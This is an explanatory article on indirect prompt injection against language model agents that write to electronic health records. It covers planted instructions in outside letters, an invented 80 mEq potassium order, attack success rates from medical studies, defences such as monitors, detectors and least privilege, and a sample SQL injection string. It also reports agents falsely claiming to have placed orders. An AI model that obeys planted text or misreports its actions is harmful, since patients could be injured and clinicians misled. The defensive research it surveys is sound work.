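# Limiting what language model agents may write to safety-critical records

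## What can go wrong when an agent both reads documents and writes to a medical record?

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to operate other software. A medical agent might read a patient's letters and test results, then place an order or edit the chart. Medical records are safety-critical because people and machines act on the entries, and a wrong one, such as a missing allergy or an excessive dose, can injure someone. An agent may write a wrong entry because the model makes a mistake or because text in a document it read steered it. Software outside the model can limit the damage by controlling which of the agent's writes take effect.

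### Agents, tool calls and health records

An agent works in a loop in which the model calls a software tool, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a post for the trade association of health record software companies, Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) use a colonoscopy referral to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot might draft a scheduling message for a staff member to send. An agent could find the eligible patient, make contact, offer appointment times, book one and trigger the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless the agent flags a problem. Roberts and Kowalczyk note that some functions like these already exist in health software, often in administrative work that nobody formally classifies as clinical.

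The model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a search of one patient's laboratory results for potassium. The program around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text the model receives on its next turn. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 tasks from real consultations between doctors and found that a task took 27 tool calls on average. The agents never saw a whole chart at once. They had to query it piece by piece, as a clinician clicks through tabs, and work from the results.

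The chart here is an electronic health record. The eCQI Resource Center's *Electronic health record (EHR)*, a US government reference page, defines this as a digital record of a patient's health information that grows over one or more visits and across care settings. The record can hold structured fields, such as a medication list or a blood pressure, and free text, such as progress notes.

Outside software commonly reaches these records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and web interface that the major record vendors support. FHIR sorts entries into types. A laboratory result is an Observation, a medication order is a MedicationRequest, an order for a test or referral is a ServiceRequest, and a note or letter is a DocumentReference. HL7, the standards organisation that publishes FHIR, specifies the web command for each operation on an entry. To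 read an entry, a program sends a GET with the entry's type and identifier, and the server returns the current contents without changing the record. To create an entry, the program sends a POST containing the new content, and the server assigns an identifier, stores the entry, and replies with the code for "created". Other commands update and delete entries. A search can use either GET or POST, so the command alone does not always show whether a request will change anything.

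### Why a wrong entry does more harm than a wrong answer

If a chatbot tells a doctor the wrong dose, the doctor can see the answer and question it. A wrong order is harder to catch, partly because it stays in the record. Under HL7's FHIR specification, a server should return the same content whenever a program later reads a new entry, even if the entry is wrong. Deleting the entry may not undo the harm either, because a nurse may already have given the dose. In FHIR, a deletion removes only the record and implies nothing about the thing it describes.

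People and software also act on an entry without having seen how the agent produced it. A pharmacist who fills an order sees a drug, a dose and a patient, which may not reveal that the dose came from a misread letter. An allergy checker compares each new prescription with the stored allergy list, so if an agent wrongly removes an allergy, the checker will not flag a prescription that conflicts with it. A second agent may later read the first one's entry and base its own entries on it.

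Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, sorted the errors an agent can make when handling a record into eight types, then produced each type by editing correct runs. Seven types concern the agent's requests to the record. The eighth is a misquoted value in the agent's reasoning or answer.

| Error | What changes | Possible harm (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | A request carries another real patient's number | 1–3 |
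| Dose size | A potassium or magnesium dose becomes ten times too large or too small | 2–3 |
| Unit swap | The number stays, but the unit changes, for example from mEq to mg | 1–2 |
| Ignored result | The agent orders despite a normal test, or fails to order after an abnormal one | 0–3 |
| Skipped check | The agent orders without the laboratory lookup that should come first | 1–2 |
| False completion | The agent reports an order that it never placed | 1–3 |
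| Wrong code | A valid code refers to a different drug, test or referral | 1–3 |

On this scale, 0 means no plausible effect on the patient, 2 means temporary harm that needs treatment, and 3 means anything from permanent harm to death. Ghafouri assigned the levels by rule, and no clinician has reviewed them. Because the errors were deliberate, the table shows what can go wrong but not how often. For five of the seven errors (dose size, unit swap, ignored result, skipped check and wrong code), the agent's closing answer was the same in every faulty run as in the correct one, so a supervisor who read only that answer could not have noticed the error.

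### Where untrusted text enters a chart

Untrusted text is any text the agent reads that someone other than its authorised user or operator could have written. Nearly all such text in a medical record is honest, and much of it is necessary. For example, a letter from a kidney clinic may contain the one fact that makes a drug dangerous for this patient. But the agent's operator cannot vouch for who wrote such text.

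Charts take in a lot of this material. HL7 describes the DocumentReference type as covering clinical notes and scanned paper, among many other things, and its draft of the next FHIR version adds PDFs and digital records of faxes. Letters and summaries arrive from other institutions, often without anyone retyping them. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital interoperability push moving from adoption to 'routine' use, ONC says* reports on a federal survey which found that, in 2023, 87% of US nonfederal acute care hospitals received health information electronically from outside and 78% integrated outside data into their records without manual entry. Patients also add text through portal messages and pre-visit forms.

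Copied notes are a less obvious way for untrusted text to reach the agent. A doctor who is short of time might paste two paragraphs from an outside discharge letter into a progress note and sign it. The record then lists the doctor as the author of the whole note, including sentences the doctor did not write and perhaps only skimmed. A rule that classifies staff notes as trusted and outside letters as untrusted would classify the pasted sentences as trusted.

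### Indirect prompt injection

A prompt is the text that an operator or user gives a model to tell it what to do. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that the agent reads while working, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter feeds the CV to the model.

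The attack is possible because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text. As David C explains, current language models have no boundary between instructions and data; they predict the next piece of text from everything so far. Developers can make the attack harder by training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions or by marking which passages are data, but neither method creates that boundary. Although a model does not follow every planted instruction, its developers cannot guarantee that it will never follow one.

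In a clinic, the incoming letter takes the place of the CV. *Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025), written by a general practitioner for colleagues, describes an agent with access to the patient's record that processes incoming correspondence, arranges investigations and books consultations. Such an agent reads text from strangers and acts on the record in the same loop.

Armitage worries mostly about leaks. He discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could have sent an email containing a prompt that made the assistant pass the user's personal information back to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. Security engineers call protection against leaks confidentiality and protection against wrongful changes integrity. The same injection technique can attack either,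 but a defence of one may not protect the other. If a hospital stopped an agent from sending anything outside its own network, it would prevent many leaks, but the agent could still write the wrong dose into a chart on that network. Wrong writes are an integrity problem, which arises in any field where an agent reads outsiders' text and can change something that people or machines rely on, such as the settings of an infusion pump or the maintenance log of an aircraft.

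### An illustration: the potassium order

The following case is invented. A clinician asks an agent to check a patient's latest blood potassium and to order a replacement if it is low. The clinician's rule is 10 mEq of oral potassium for every 0.1 mmol/L by which the result falls below 3.5. (The milliequivalent, mEq, measures an amount of charged particles; for potassium it equals a millimole.) The latest result is 3.2 mmol/L, so the correct dose is

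(3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 0.1 × 10 mEq = 30 mEq.

The agent needs one GET, for the potassium Observation, and one POST, for a MedicationRequest of 30 mEq.

The chart also holds an otherwise ordinary letter from an outside clinic, with one sentence instructing automated systems that handle this patient's potassium to order 80 mEq. If the agent opens the letter while looking for background on the patient's potassium and the model follows that instruction, the agent sends a POST for 80 mEq. The order has the right patient and drug and is well-formed FHIR. HL7's specification allows a server to reject an entry that is malformed or breaks the institution's own rules. If the institution has no rule about this dose, the server stores the order and reports success.

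Too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the risk is greater when the kidneys clear it poorly. Real protocols account for this. Houston Methodist's *Outpatient Electrolyte Replacement Protocol* (2026), which covers potassium given into a vein, applies only if the patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is below 1.5, the potassium is below 3.5 and the laboratory results are recent. The invented case leaves out kidney function to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and it is not a guide to treatment.

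### MedAgentBench

The dosing rule, but not the letter, follows the potassium task in MedAgentBench, a public environment for testing how well agents handle a health record. Two internal-medicine physicians wrote its 300 tasks, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models. The 100 patient profiles come from de-identified Stanford records with up to five years of test results, vital signs, diagnoses and orders. The agent can use nine FHIR functions and has at most eight rounds. In each round, it can send a GET request, send a POST request or finish.

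The tasks fall into ten families, five of which can involve a write (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Same Patient, Different Order*). In one family the agent records a measurement, and in another it places a request for a service. In the other three, the right action depends on a laboratory value or its age, and is sometimes to order nothing. One of these three is the potassium family, and in the benchmark's version the agent must order a follow-up blood test along with the medication.

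Researchers rely heavily on MedAgentBench, but it has two important gaps for studying dangerous writes. First, few tasks require a medication order. Ghafouri counts only three among the 300, and had to write 15 more potassium and magnesium tasks to study dosing errors. Second, nothing the agent writes reaches the record. When an agent sends a POST request, the benchmark checks that the content parses, returns a message that the order succeeded, and discards the content. The benchmark's designers chose this because restarting the environment took about 90 seconds. Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed that the orders are not saved. Over 1,000 runs, their agents submitted 189 service requests, and at the end the server held none. Some orders went to addresses that the real server would have rejected, and the agents still received success messages.

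MedAgentBench can show whether an agent proposes the right order, but it cannot show a bad entry persisting until a nurse or another program finds it. PhysicianBench comes closer to showing this because each task runs on its own live FHIR server, writes change the stored record, and for orders the grading code looks up what the agent actually created. According to *Medmarks*, a second version of MedAgentBench adds 300 multi-step tasks. It also gives the agent memory and simpler tools, with which GPT-4.1 reached 91% success. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the underlying environment as unchanged. All of these tasks describe ordinary clinical work, so a researcher who wants to study the planted letter has to add it to them.

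### The monitor and least privilege

A monitor is trusted code outside the model that every tool call must pass through and that can block the call. In the potassium case, the monitor would receive the agent's POST before the record server did, check the patient, drug and dose, and either forward the request or block it. It would typically use deterministic checks, which are rules in ordinary code that always give the same verdict on the same request. A persuasive sentence in a letter has no effect on code that only compares numbers. David C recommends putting more design effort into safeguards like this, which constrain what the system can do, than into keeping malicious text away from the model. But the monitor has to cover every route to the record, since an agent with a second, general-purpose web tool could bypass it. It also enforces only the rules that somebody wrote. A monitor that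 allows any oral potassium order up to 100 mEq would pass both the correct 30 mEq and the planted 80 mEq.

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs. The potassium agent needs to read one patient's laboratory results and create one kind of order. It does not need to edit the allergy list or open other patients' charts, and withholding those permissions prevents a range of bad outcomes whatever the model does. David C's way of estimating the danger shows why this helps. He assumes that an attacker could use the agent's tools directly and asks what the worst result would be. He also cites a stricter rule, from an exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The outside clinic cannot place orders in this hospital, so under that rule an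 agent that has opened the clinic's letter could not place them either. Ordinary least privilege would still let the agent order 80 mEq of potassium, because that order needs the same permission as an order for 30 mEq.

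## How often does text in a record change what a model does?

Researchers measure prompt injection by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In medical tests published between December 2025 and October 2026, the rate for undefended models ranged from under 20% to 100%. Differences between the models explain part of that range, and much of the rest comes from where the researchers placed the planted text and what they counted as success.

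Most of these tests counted a success when the model wrote something wrong, such as a recommendation for a dangerous drug or a false diagnosis in a report. Fewer counted wrong actions the agent took through its tools. An agent that has concluded from a letter that a patient needs 80 mEq of potassium may go on to order it, but it may also state the conclusion and never act on it. The rate of wrong statements therefore can't be used as the rate of wrong orders.

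### Advice in a conversation

Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and commercial models in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025). Their 12 scenarios ranged from red ginseng for a patient with diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Each conversation had six turns. In half of the conversations, software added the attacker's text to the patient's message at the third turn, and the researchers checked whether the model recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth.

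Each of three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) went through every scenario three times with the planted text and three times without it, for a total of 216 conversations. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with the planted text (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without it. The patient asked about safety at the fifth turn, but the unsafe advice persisted at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 conversations with the planted text.

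In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three flagship models of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four. None of them recommended it without the planted text. Five runs of one scenario show that the attack can work on a large model, but they are weak evidence of how often it would work in general.

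These rates do not apply directly to a letter in a chart. The attacker's text always arrived inside the patient's own message, as it would if someone had tampered with the software between the patient and the model. A model normally treats the patient's message as a request to fulfil, whereas it receives a letter as material to read. The models also only gave advice and could not place orders.

### Documents, and the severity of the answer

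Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, compared the two routes directly. Their Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark has 9,697 items built from medical exam questions and questions about research papers. Most items contain no attack and test whether a model stays useful. The attacker's text is in the user's question in 644 items and in an accompanying document, such as a false guideline update, in 582. They tested 13 open models from 2023 to 2025 on a tenth of the items. Their totals work out to 131 attacked questions per model, so one answer moves a rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

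Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 4 for the harm it could do. (This is a different scale from Ghafouri's, which stops at 3.) The benchmark has two main measures:

ASR2 = answers graded 2 or higher ÷ attacked questions

CHER3 = answers graded 3 or higher ÷ attacked questions

ASR stands for attack success rate and CHER for clinical harm event rate. Despite its name, ASR2 counts every answer that is at least moderately harmful, whether or not the model obeyed the attacker. Subtracting CHER3 from ASR2 gives the share of answers graded exactly 2, which means moderate harm.

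The two measures can differ widely. When the attacker's text was in the question, the model Qwen-2.5-32B had an ASR2 of 79.1% and a CHER3 of 68.7%. When the text was in a document, ASR2 was still 59.4%, but CHER3 was 1.6%, which is a single answer. Lee, Jang and Choi attribute this difference to the content of the answers. Text in the question tended to produce a concrete decision about a drug, a dose or the urgency of a case, which the judge graded as severe. Text in a document more often affected how the answer framed the matter or what it cited.

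Without defences, CHER3 ranged from 64.2% to 98.5% across the 13 models for text in the question, and from 1.6% to 64.1% for text in a document. The four highest CHER3 values for documents came from models that their developers had tuned on medical text. ASR2 for documents was at least 53.1% for every model.

For an agent that writes to a record, CHER3 is probably a better guide than ASR2 because it counts concrete wrong decisions, which could become orders. The choice of measure can also change whether a defence appears to work. One defence used stricter standing instructions that told the model to rank them above any document. For MedGemma-27B, it cut CHER3 for documents from 26.6% to 10.9% but left ASR2 at 56.2%.

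The high rates may be inflated, because the scoring program could not read about 27% of the judge's verdicts on attacked questions and the researchers counted all of these as unsafe. That scoring choice cannot explain a rate as low as 1.6%. The benchmark also does not measure how often an agent would come across a harmful document, because the model was shown one in every case.

### Several models discussing one case

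A second model might catch what the first one missed. In October 2026, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner tested this in *The Model Knows Better* with two published systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, in which several model-driven "clinicians" discuss a case before they decide. They took 591 multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam and ended each patient description with an added passage that argued for a wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage they used, two instructed the model and six were written to persuade it. They counted an attack as successful when a system that had answered correctly without the passage switched to the answer the passage argued for.

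With Qwen3.8-27B, the planted passage succeeded in 28.7% of cases against a single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). Discussion helps when the models make different mistakes, but here they all read the same planted passage. When MDAgents used Llama, the attack raised the share of cases in which most of the team agreed on a wrong answer from about one fifth to almost two thirds.

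Sakib and colleagues also reran the 582 document attacks from MPIB. A single Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer graded 2 or higher in 28.9% of them, compared with 53% to 61% for the older Qwen-2.5 models in the original study. The newer model may be more resistant, but the two studies used different judges, which could account for some of the gap. Both studies again measured answers rather than actions.

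### Reports and tool calls

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, attacked a working application that generates medical reports. He ran the tests in May and June 2026, using synthetic patients and five small commercial models. He compared the original design, in which one agent had every tool, with a redesign that split the job between several agents and gave each only the data and tools it needed. He ran 300 attacks on the original and 200 on the redesign.

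Text planted in records that the application retrieved for comparison succeeded in 31% of attempts on the original version and 10% on the redesign. Text planted in the free-text fields that describe a patient's visit succeeded in 42% of attempts on the original and 25% on the redesign. A third route, in which a logged-in user tampered with requests on their way to the server, succeeded in 59% of attempts on the original. The redesign removed that route by assembling the model's prompt on the server.

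Most of the successful attacks produced a wrong report. Kearns sorted the attacks by goal after he had the results. Attempts to change the Covid-19 diagnosis through the free-text fields succeeded in 23 of 30 trials on the original and 22 of 30 on the redesign. Attempts to make the agent misuse a tool, the wrong action in this study, succeeded in 7 of 25 trials on the original and none of 25 on the redesign. On the redesign, the model still attempted the call in six of those seven cases, but a list of permitted tools blocked it.

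The potassium order in the invented case looks more like the changed diagnosis than the misused tool, because ordering potassium is part of the agent's job. However, 30 trials is a small sample, Kearns ran each scenario only once per model and design, and he scored all the outcomes himself.

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) tested agents in simulated software from 14 fields, including medical services. The agents acted through tools, and after each run a program checked the state of the simulated system to see whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. Alarming text alone did not count as a successful attack. The table shows the medical results for attacks by a third party on an honest user's task, alongside the share of ordinary medical tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

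| Software around the model | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 19.1% | 91.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 86.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 47.2% | 66.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 48.2% | 68.4% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.1% | 81.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7% | 66.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 62.1% | 35.8% |
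| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.9% | 91.0% |

A model's skill at ordinary tasks did not predict how well it resisted attacks. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the same share of ordinary tasks, but attacks succeeded more than three times as often against DeepSeek. Good overall resistance did not carry over to medicine either. Attacks on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25.2% of the time across all 14 fields, but about twice as often in the medical field.

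These figures come closest to answering this section's question, but they do not measure how often a planted letter succeeds, because the attackers could also alter the descriptions of the agent's tools or its "skills", which are files of instructions that the agent loads. Those routes were often more effective. Across all fields, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 83.3% of cases through skills and 22.2% through the data in its environment. The medical rates also combine every kind of harmful goal, so they do not measure how often an agent makes a wrong entry.

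The researchers refined each attack for up to ten rounds against an older model, GPT-5.1, kept the attacks that worked, and replayed them unchanged against the other models. A stray instruction in a letter would probably succeed less often than these attacks did. An attacker who refined the text against the hospital's own agent, or who could keep trying, might succeed more often.

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were the newest models in the platform's tests, and the rates may differ for models released since. Within OpenClaw, the medical rate fell from 48.2% with GPT-5.2 to 19.1% with GPT-5.5, which still means that almost one attempt in five ended in the action the attacker wanted. The rate could fall much further if later models continue that improvement.

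### Defences on or inside the model

Developers can try to make the model more resistant, or clean up the text before the model reads it. To make the model more resistant, they can train it to put its operator's instructions first, mark the record as data, warn the model to ignore instructions in the record, or repeat the task after the record. To clean up the text, they can use a detector, a separate program (often a smaller language model) that reads the text first and flags or removes anything that looks like an injection. In an opinion article, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) recommend both training on examples of attacks and screening inputs, as layers in a wider set of controls.

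The measured results for these two layers are less encouraging. Sakib and colleagues compared seven existing defences with one of their own. The table shows how often the planted passage still succeeded against MDAgents on the exam questions.

| Defence | With Qwen3.8-27B | With Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
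| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor (finds and removes injections) | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign (a Llama model trained to resist) | not tested | 54.7% |
| Check of clinical judgements (their own) | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Markers around the record made no useful difference. The trained model was only slightly more resistant, and it lowered the accuracy of MDAgents on medical questions without an attack from 81.4% to 61.9%. The detectors did better, but PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel withhold the answer whenever they flag a record, so someone in a clinic would then have to do the task by hand.

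Medical text is particularly difficult for detectors because they look for instructions aimed at a model, and a false clinical opinion need not contain any. It can read like the assessments and recommendations that clinicians routinely write. When the researchers used the best existing defence against each kind of passage, it stopped both kinds that gave the model instructions, but a passage that presented the wrong answer as the view of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. PromptArmor flagged none of the attack texts from MPIB.

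Kearns found much the same with a detector in his redesigned application. It rejected 2 of the 20 free-text scenarios, both generic commands to override earlier instructions. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded on the original, at most six of them because of the detector. Two scenarios written in the style of a physician's note passed the detector and succeeded against every model. Kearns did not apply the detector to retrieved records.

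Another approach is to have a small model rewrite the text to remove the attacker's instructions. Lee, Jang and Choi tried this on both questions and documents, and the results depended heavily on the model. Cleaning the documents cut CHER3 from 26.6% to 15.6% for MedGemma-27B but raised it from 64.1% to 75.0% for MMed-Llama-3-8B, another medical model. When the attacker's text was in the question, no defence brought CHER3 below 50.7% for any model. A combination that cleaned both the question and the documents also increased the share of harmless questions that Meditron-70B refused from 16.0% to 33.6%. The researchers describe their rewriting defences as diagnostic tools, not products for hospitals.

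After a system had followed the planted passage, Sakib and colleagues showed the passage to the same model again and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases. Their defence therefore makes this check a separate step, instead of looking for injections. One model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgement supports the system's answer, another model checks each judgement against the findings alone. The defence deletes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

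In the potassium case, the 80 mEq dose in the letter is a judgement, and a checking model given a result of 3.2 mmol/L and the clinician's rule should reject it. But the defence assumes that findings are true. If the letter instead contained a false potassium result of 2.7 mmol/L, the clinician's rule would give (3.5 − 2.7) ÷ 0.1 × 10 mEq = 80 mEq, and the wrong dose would appear well supported in the check. Sakib and colleagues say that altered findings are outside the scope of their defence and need checking at their source.

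The check can also remove truthful advice that the model cannot confirm. On the hardest set of questions, MDAgents with Qwen answered 37% correctly without a note, 83% with a truthful note in the record, and 52% when the defence screened that note. An outside specialist's letter, like the note, is useful because it contains information the reader did not already have.

Published defences of this kind have often failed once attackers adapted to them. Sakib and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who could read the system's answer and rewrite the passage up to five times. On 100 exam questions, the attacker succeeded 54% to 84% of the time without the defence and 27% to 35% with it.

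## Which assumptions of ordinary software fail when a model chooses the write?

Defences that clean the text or train the model let some attacks through, so the software around the model has to provide the remaining protection. Engineers have protected databases with such software for decades, but many of their methods make assumptions about the program that sends the write. Six of those assumptions fail when a language model chooses what to send.

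### Data is not executed

Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a program looks up patients by surname and builds each command by pasting whatever the user typed between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = 'Okafor'`

A user who types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name closes the quotation early, and the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

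The second condition is true for every row, so the database returns every patient. This is SQL injection, and variants of it can change or delete records.

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it handles the surname, so it can only treat what the user typed as a name to search for. As David C points out, this holds for any input, so engineers don't have to recognise malicious surnames. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, after a decade of breaches led developers to adopt safer defaults.

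*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places SQL injection in a family of flaws in which software treats an attacker's data as commands. Engineers contained the older flaws in this family by separating data from commands structurally, after attempts to detect bad input had failed. A database can keep them separate because SQL has a grammar, but English grammar doesn't mark whether a sentence is a command to the model reading it or just content. "Order 80 mEq of potassium" is the same sentence in a clinician's request and in an outside letter, and because developers train models to follow instructions, a model may act on either.

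An agent also needs to follow some of the instructions it reads, which makes a boundary hard to draw even in principle. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is summarising one issue in a software project, finds that it depends on another, and summarises both. A discharge letter asking the family doctor to repeat a potassium test in a week is also an instruction, and an agent that ignored it would be doing its job badly. An agent can't tell a useful instruction from an injection by the sentence alone because, according to Christodorescu and colleagues, the difference lies in where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

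Code can restore the boundary one step later, at the agent's tool call. The letter has no formal grammar, but the tool call does, because it names a function and fills in fields. A monitor can require that the dose is a number, that the unit comes from a short list, and that the patient is the one whose chart the clinician opened. The letter cannot add a function that the monitor doesn't recognise, but it can still influence the number in the dose field, and both 30 and 80 would pass these checks.

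### The same input gives the same output

Engineers depend on repeatability when they reproduce a fault, replay a log to find out how an entry came about, or resend a request that timed out without knowing whether the first one took effect. Ordinary programs vary too, but an engineer can usually trace the variation to something that changed, such as the timing of two requests.

A model builds its output piece by piece, each time assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces and picking one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a piece other than the most likely one. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how this affects clinical orders. They used the first ten tasks from each of the five MedAgentBench families that can involve a write, and tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card. Each model ran each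 task five times with identical inputs at a temperature of 0.05, which almost always gives the most likely piece, and five times at 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs.

They then compared the orders themselves, including the address on the record server that the agent sent each one to. The table counts only tasks in which the agent placed an order in at least one of the five runs. A task can appear in several rows.

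| Across five identical runs | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in some way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order present in some runs and absent in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

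Adding runs can only increase the number of tasks that show a difference, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also calculated how often two runs of the same task disagreed. The averages, in the order of the table's columns, were 8%, 29%, 33% and 78%.

The researchers used the benchmark's record server to test whether sending a request to a different address matters. The server created the order when they sent a service request to the address for service requests, but it returned an error and created nothing when they sent the same content to its general address.

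Most of the missing orders came with no error. In the 26 tasks where Llama placed the order in some runs but not others, 72 runs produced no order, and in 61 of those the agent declared itself finished. Some of these may have been the correct runs, since three of the five families include cases where the agent should order nothing. Other omissions were clearly faults. In three referral tasks, Qwen placed the referral in four runs out of five. In the fifth, it sent malformed content and repeated the mistake when it retried.

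Of the 28 Llama tasks in which the clinical content changed, 23 differed in the code that identifies the test, measurement or service, 18 in a recorded value, 5 in the medication and 3 in the dose, with some overlap. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run stored "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure (the higher number), another stored 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower number), and a third stored 77 under the diastolic code.

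The benchmark's score hid much of this variation. The verdict stayed the same while the orders changed in 22 of the 43 Llama tasks at the higher temperature, and in all ten of the Qwen tasks whose orders differed. Of the 38 such tasks across all four columns, 36 failed every time. The other two passed every time, but only the wording of a label changed, so no agent passed all five runs of a task while changing what it ordered. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but leaves open whether a capable agent would pass with different orders from run to run. These agents passed only 18% to 31% of their runs, and Bellibatlu and colleagues say that their rates should not be generalised.

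Compression may also have contributed. When the researchers reran Qwen at 0.7 with less compression, the orders differed again in all ten tasks where they had differed before, but in other ways. The addresses no longer differed, while omissions rose from four of the ten tasks to all ten.

A hospital could set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. The researchers tried this with 12 combinations of model, settings and question. When the computer handled one request at a time, 20 identical calls gave identical text in every combination. When other requests arrived at the same moment, 4 of the 12 combinations gave more than one answer. This happens because a busy server processes requests in batches, and the mix of requests in a batch slightly changes the arithmetic inside the model. The differences were mostly in wording, and the test didn't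 involve orders. Even so, a hospital whose clinicians share a server can't assume that a temperature of zero will make an agent give the same output every time.

Code can restore repeatability for the parts of a write that follow a rule. In the potassium case, the model could pass on the request while an ordinary function fetches the result and calculates the dose. For a result of 3.2 mmol/L, that function returns 30 mEq every time. The program can also save the order the model proposed, so a retry resends it instead of having the model generate a new one.

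### Valid credentials mean valid intent

When a program places an order, the record server checks the program's credentials, such as an access token, and looks up what that program may do. It cannot check why the program is placing the order. With ordinary software, checking credentials and permissions is usually enough, because a developer wrote the program for a known job and other people can inspect the code. For example, when the pharmacy system sends an order with valid credentials, a pharmacist probably asked for it.

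Security engineers have long known one exception, the confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a print service may have permission to open every file on a hospital's network. If a visitor who is not allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, the service will do so, without any stolen password or break-in. One remedy is for the service to use the visitor's permissions for that job. Another is a capability, which Narisetty and colleagues describe as an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The visitor has no such token to give the service for the payroll file, so the service can't open it.

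An agent that places the order in the outside clinic's letter is also a confused deputy, because the agent can order drugs in this hospital and the clinic can't. David C argues that the usual remedies don't carry over, and calls language models "inherently confusable". The print service receives the visitor's request separately and can tell whose it is, but the model receives the clinician's request, the letter and the laboratory results as one stream, and its tool call doesn't record which of them led to the order. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) describes the same weakness in a live product, where text from one connected app could lead the model to misuse another app's tools.

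Credentials also stay the same when the task changes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on one issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it no longer needs to write. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but nobody could have listed the agent's permissions before the user typed the request. Clearing the agent's memory and working out new permissions for each request would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If it keeps its memory, any untrusted text it has read stays there while its permissions change.

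Code around the model can attach the clinician, the patient and the task to every request, and the monitor can refuse anything that doesn't match. That would stop a letter from getting the potassium agent to order an opioid or to write in another patient's chart. The 80 mEq order would still pass, since only its dose is wrong.

### A passed test predicts the next run

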